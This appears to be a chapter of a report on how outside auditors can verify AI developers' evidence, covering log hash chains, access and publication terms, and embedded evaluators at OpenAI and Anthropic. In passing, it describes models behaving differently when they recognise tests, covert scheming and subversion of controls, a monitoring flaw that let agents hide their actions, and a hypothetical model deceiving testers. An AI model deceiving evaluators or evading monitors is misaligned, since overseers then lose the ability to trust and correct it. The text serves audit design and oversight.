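Proofs about single replies don't tell an auditor whether she has seen all of them. For that she needs the developer's log, and a hash chain can make later changes to a log visible. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

If the developer edits or deletes entry 500 in a hash-chained log of 1,000 entries, hash 500 and every hash after it change. Anyone who kept the original final hash will see that the new one is different. Somebody outside the company has to keep that hash, because a developer that holds the only copy can edit the entry, recalculate every hash from that point on and present a consistent chain. The developer could also show different chains to different people, unless those people compare the hashes they received.

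Like the daily commitments suggested earlier, a hash chain can't reveal events that the system never recorded. It also preserves false entries along with true ones, so it is useful to have a protected machine write the entries. A hash can also be correct even though the record is incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, report that a monitoring service had to set aside its records of 82 public addresses because it might have read only part of the content. In 74 of these cases, it had stopped at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The hashes were valid, but only for the content the service had read.

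Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want important records to show whether the observation finished, which population it came from, and what it excluded and why. A developer could still falsify these details, but it could no longer omit them.

| Method | What it proves | Cost | What it leaves open | Reading and changing activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution | A trusted copy of the model gives the same answers, within a tolerance | About as much computing as the original run, plus access to the weights | Changes smaller than the tolerance, and replies nobody rechecks | Both, for whoever holds the weights |
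| Protected hardware | Known software ran on the committed weights and produced this result | About 48 times ordinary GPU inference in one prototype without a GPU, and perhaps five times with protected GPUs | Physical attacks by the host, blocked results, and service outside the protected machines | Both, if the approved code allows it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights and an exact procedure produced this reply | Roughly 40 to 95 times the normal computation in Sable and FlashProve | Replies without proofs, filters outside the procedure, long transcripts, and sometimes sampling | Current systems usually allow neither, though a developer could prove selected activations |
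| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has changed the entries since an outsider received the hash | Very little computing, plus an outsider to keep the hashes | Events the system never recorded, and entries that were false from the start | Neither, though it can protect a record of activations |

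## Access, independence and publication terms for auditors

A developer could prove that its committed weights produced every answer in an audit and still approve the auditor's staff, limit her questions and cut her report. Only the audit's terms, set by contract or law, can prevent that. Each term guards against a particular failure, so a contract that is generous on one term may still let the developer control the result through another.

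| Term | Failure it counters | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor chooses the models and samples | The host shows her a favourable part of the evidence | The list she chooses from may be incomplete |
| Access covers training and internal use | She tests only a finished model in a prepared environment | The host may not mention a relevant training run |
| The developer cannot veto findings | Only favourable reviews reach the public | The developer may not invite a critical auditor again |
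| The report marks each redaction | Readers mistake an edited report for a complete one | Readers still can't judge the missing evidence |
| Payment does not depend on results | She earns more for a favourable verdict | She may soften the verdict to win the next contract |
| Staff may speak freely | People who know about a fault can't tell her | Staff may fear for their jobs |
| A third party settles disputes | The host rules on its own refusals | The third party may be slow, or close to the host |

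In the earlier example, five small changes reduced the measured rate of unsafe actions from 2% to 0.13%. With a ban on vetoes, the auditor's report would have kept its sentence about the missing business customers. The right to choose samples might not have restored those customers' tasks, because their contracts forbade sharing them. No term in the table would have revealed that the engineer changed the threshold, because detecting that takes a technical check.

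### Who chooses the evidence

Most of the recent proposals concern embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments. They make an exception for customers' sensitive data, and this exception could still keep the business customers' tasks out of the audit.

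*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly from the research organisation GovAI, adds a rule that a developer would have to give an evaluator anything she asks for unless it has a specific reason to refuse. It would have to tell her that reason. The rule helps only with evidence she knows to ask for.

Charnock and colleagues set out a range of options for each of seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms they work under, what they publish, and where they take serious concerns. A developer could, for example, publish nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report. They recommend continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also list unannounced visits, which would give a host no time to prepare.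 Continuous assessment has some of the same effect, because a company would find it hard to behave unusually well for months.

At a minimum, they want evaluators to examine how the developer monitors and restricts the AI agents it uses internally, and whether its models are aligned, meaning that they behave as the developer intends. Outsiders have few other ways to check any of this, particularly for models that only employees use.

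Access to training records matters because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in one Apollo Research test of GPT-5.5, the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs of such awareness in 52% of samples. Apollo argues that testing the final model will therefore not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. It wants outsiders to study versions of the model saved during training, the behaviour that training rewarded, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it intends to carry out such assessments itself, but its argument doesn't depend on who does them.

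Apollo's own design starts from claims. In its pilot at OpenAI, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes, it will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
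- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The other claims depend on the one about detectable reasoning, because clean records of internal use would prove little if a model could plan subversion without leaving readable traces.

Once both sides have agreed on a claim, the developer can less easily dispute which evidence is relevant. For instance, Apollo needs the training rewards to test whether training rewarded subversion. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI will supply those rewards, along with code, datasets and reasoning traces, and will let Apollo query versions saved during training. But Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods, so a serious fault outside them could go unexamined. The broader mandate that Charnock and colleagues want would let evaluators investigate unexpected findings.

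Contracts also need to cover computing power. OpenAI's playbook cites a UK government test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. A host that limited an auditor's budget could therefore make its model look less dangerous without altering the model or the records. OpenAI recommends that reports state the budget, the claim under test, and the model, tools and safeguards, subject to security and confidentiality. These details would also make an accidental substitution easier to notice.

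### Two ways to grade an audit

Readers can't tell from the word "audit" how much the auditor had to take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show it. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation. They can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level.

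Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, for advanced developers in general, and set the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the top two levels infeasible for now, for technical and organisational reasons, so on their scale nobody can yet carry out an audit that would rule out a dishonest host.

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade three kinds of independence from 0 to 3 and take the lowest as the overall grade:

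g = min(P, S, E)

P covers who controls the auditor. A company reviewing itself scores 0, a separate organisation paid by the company scores 2, and an auditor appointed and paid by someone else, with enforceable access rights, scores 3. S covers the components that the auditor's AI tools share with the audited system, since two copies of a model tend to miss the same faults. E covers who could have altered the evidence unnoticed. Logs under the company's control score 1, records with an outside commitment score 2, and records produced by protected hardware can score 3.

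Using the lowest score prevents a strength in one area from hiding a weakness in another. An auditor with impeccable finances and a different model could score 3, 3 and 0 if her only evidence was the audited agent's account of itself. Her average would be 2, but her grade would be 0. The rule discards information, since scores of 1, 1 and 1 produce the same grade as 1, 3 and 3. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to report all three scores.

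On this scale, parts of the METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI would score poorly despite the investigators' care. The investigators came from outside organisations, but most of the reading was done by an OpenAI model that had also powered some of the agents under investigation. A finding based only on that model's reading would probably score 0 for S. If a person rechecked the finding, S would rise to 3, but the grade could then be no higher than 1 because OpenAI controlled the logs.

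Extra AI reviewers help less than one might expect. If the mistakes of n reviewers have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are worth about 1.8, and no number is worth more than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an agent would surface only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see, but they chose two important inputs to that calculation instead of measuring them. The low figure is an illustration of how shared weaknesses compound, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a finding about real audits.

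An insurer deciding how far to rely on a report might prefer the scale that gives a single assurance level. A developer that wants to improve its next audit would learn more from the scale that gives three separate scores, because they show what to fix. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that neither scale shows whether the auditor asked the right question.

### Working inside the developer

An embedded evaluator can find faults that don't exist in a prepared test environment. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. That summer METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise, separate from the Hugging Face investigation. Soni and Mehraj, in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring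 system in pilot review*, describe one flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The flaw was in the software around the models, so an auditor who only sent prompts to a model would not have found it.

Developers have serious reasons to be careful about this access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company provides non-public information and models without the usual refusals only when an evaluation needs them, and only under strict security. Such a model answers harmful requests, so a leak could hurt people outside the company. OpenAI also reviews publications to protect its intellectual property and correct errors. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says that internal teams know their systems deeply and that outside assessments can't replace their work.

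In October Reuters reported that companies also feared embedded evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The fear is reasonable, since METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, limiting what they take off the premises and making them wait before joining a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that the protocols for its latest assessments include such waiting periods.

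On-site work can reduce some of these risks. During the summer exercise at OpenAI, the researchers used company devices that never left the building. This can protect a developer's secrets better than sending files to an auditor's office, so security concerns support embedding evaluators more than they support excluding them.

But the same precautions make evaluators more dependent on their host. OpenAI's staff accompanied the two researchers on site. An escort can stop a researcher from copying source code, but can also see what she is investigating. An evaluator who works at the host's desk and on its computer, and needs its permission to return, has what Wagner called "independence by permission", even if she sees far more than he did.

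An auditor can also lose track of how quickly the system is changing. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, the day they started, while OpenAI was expanding it. OpenAI later told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A right to return and retest would have let them check.

Embedding evaluators in the company seems worth the risks if their contract lets them report freely. Without that right, they may learn much that the public never hears, while their presence makes the company look more open than it is.

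### From the September pledges to contracts

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators employee-like access. The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter oppose evaluators having other significant business with the developers they assess, so Accenture appears to fail one of their minimum conditions. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for funding, access or reporting,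 and is discussing pilots with non-profits, which would use their own money.

Banning payment for favourable results would not remove this conflict. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year whatever she finds. If a critical report cuts her chance of renewal from 90% to 50%, her expected fee for next year falls by $800,000. A company with a larger commercial partnership has more to lose. The letter's signatories therefore want funding that continues after unflattering findings, and Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor.

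OpenAI says that it offers all its outside assessors payment that never depends on the results, though some decline it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the research group will accept no payment for its work, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs. An unpaid assessor can still want OpenAI to invite it back.

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares the terms of two of these agreements with those of the summer exercise.

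| Assessor | People and time | What they may examine | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, summer exercise | One researcher each, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, without disclosing redactions |
| Apollo | Six people, four months | Evidence on four agreed claims | Two reports, with an explanation of how redactions affect them |
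| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Selected alignment tests, models and transcripts | A report on released models only |

METR's new assignment is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. According to Mother Jones, METR had said in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

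Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training by studying models' internals. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. thezvi compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make models safer, but it is closer to outside help than to an audit.

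The agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

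OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It and Transluce have already agreed that a longer assessment with broader access should follow in early 2027. This is a fair defence of a pilot, and even thezvi welcomes the collaborations as a first step. The terms of the second assessment will make it easier to judge whether OpenAI meant its September promise.

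### What the auditor may publish

Excerpts from OpenAI's older contracts, which the company released in November 2025, required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information included the outputs of any model that OpenAI had not released by the proposed publication date. So if the company cancelled a model because of what assessors found, they could not publish those findings without its permission. Some of the excerpts also made the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor might have been unable to disclose these restrictions.

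The terms for the summer exercise were also restrictive. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. They told readers about this limit and said they expected more transparency in future.

The November agreements are better in this respect. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each restriction affects its conclusions. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights and considers them essential to the pilot. Transluce will report which extra access it requested and what OpenAI refused.

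These rights matter even when readers never see the redacted evidence. If auditors routinely say whether redactions affected their conclusions, a developer can't quietly use redactions to make a qualified finding look clean. Readers can also treat a refusal as a reason for doubt.

OpenAI's ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is harder to work around. Suppose Transluce tests four released models and an unreleased one, and finds that only the unreleased model deceives its testers. Its public report would cover only the four released models. Transluce could say that OpenAI's restrictions had affected its conclusions, but readers would not know whether the missing finding was deception or something minor. The ban may protect real product secrets, but it also covers the models about which there is the least outside evidence.

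Charnock and colleagues would give developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction is material. The Forum's signatories would also limit how long redaction can take. A time limit is useful because a finding about a model loses much of its value once the developer has replaced that model.

Someone still has to decide how even a narrow rule applies. A passage explaining how an agent evaded a monitor might be both a security risk and an embarrassment, and the developer will naturally emphasise the risk. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about a redaction, Transluce first raises it with OpenAI's contact person, then can take it to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight group within the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly,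 and the committee will receive the unredacted report.

This helps protect against a manager who wants to hide a problem from the company's leaders, but it helps less if the leaders want to hide it from the public. An outside arbitrator could read the disputed passage in confidence and decide whether it contained a genuine secret. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious concerns to a government body when the company's own oversight has failed to deal with them.

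### Employees who talk to evaluators

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the METR report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

The researchers have since criticised OpenAI's terms for outside assessors, which they say make it easy for the company to keep things hidden. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and said nobody had a good answer.

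These accounts don't directly contradict each other. An employee can break a legitimate confidentiality rule and also be right that the company gives auditors too little. An outsider can't judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. But other employees face the same uncertainty when deciding what to tell evaluators, and many would reasonably choose to say less.

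The November terms could add to their caution. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. An employee who wanted to report a fault her managers had ignored therefore could not discuss it in detail with the team without the company finding out. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people and seek formal statements about things they have learned informally, which helps if they already know whom to ask and what to ask about.

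The AI Evaluator Forum's signatories want candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, and protection for evaluators against retaliation. Their five conditions don't include similar protection for employees. A contract could let staff give evaluators confidential information relevant to the audit without fear of dismissal, while still allowing the developer to punish anyone who passes trade secrets to a competitor. Anthropic's agreement with METR provides part of this protection by leaving employees free to share confidential information.

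### What the law adds

In late September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord, a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no uniform rules and much less power than the companies they assess. The accord leaves each company in control of the evidence. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its November assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. Altman had promised more access than the accord calls for, so OpenAI could plausibly meet the accord's terms while falling short of his promise.

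Starting in 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law. One requirement is to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how the developer uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks. The developer will still choose and pay the auditor. It will also have written part of the standard the auditor applies, so an auditor could correctly report that a developer had followed a weak framework.

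The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, but they arrange those tests themselves.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives more control to a public body, the European Commission. The Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to judge compliance when the information it has obtained from the developer isn't enough, or to investigate serious risks to the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through the model's interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

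An expert appointed and paid by the Commission would score near the top for control of the auditor on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. The developer could not reject her for being too critical, limit her to convenient questions or threaten her next contract. But the developer would still operate the servers that answered her queries and keep the logs she read, so she would need some of the same technical evidence as a private auditor, such as a signed hardware statement identifying the model. The Commission could make that evidence a condition of the evaluation.
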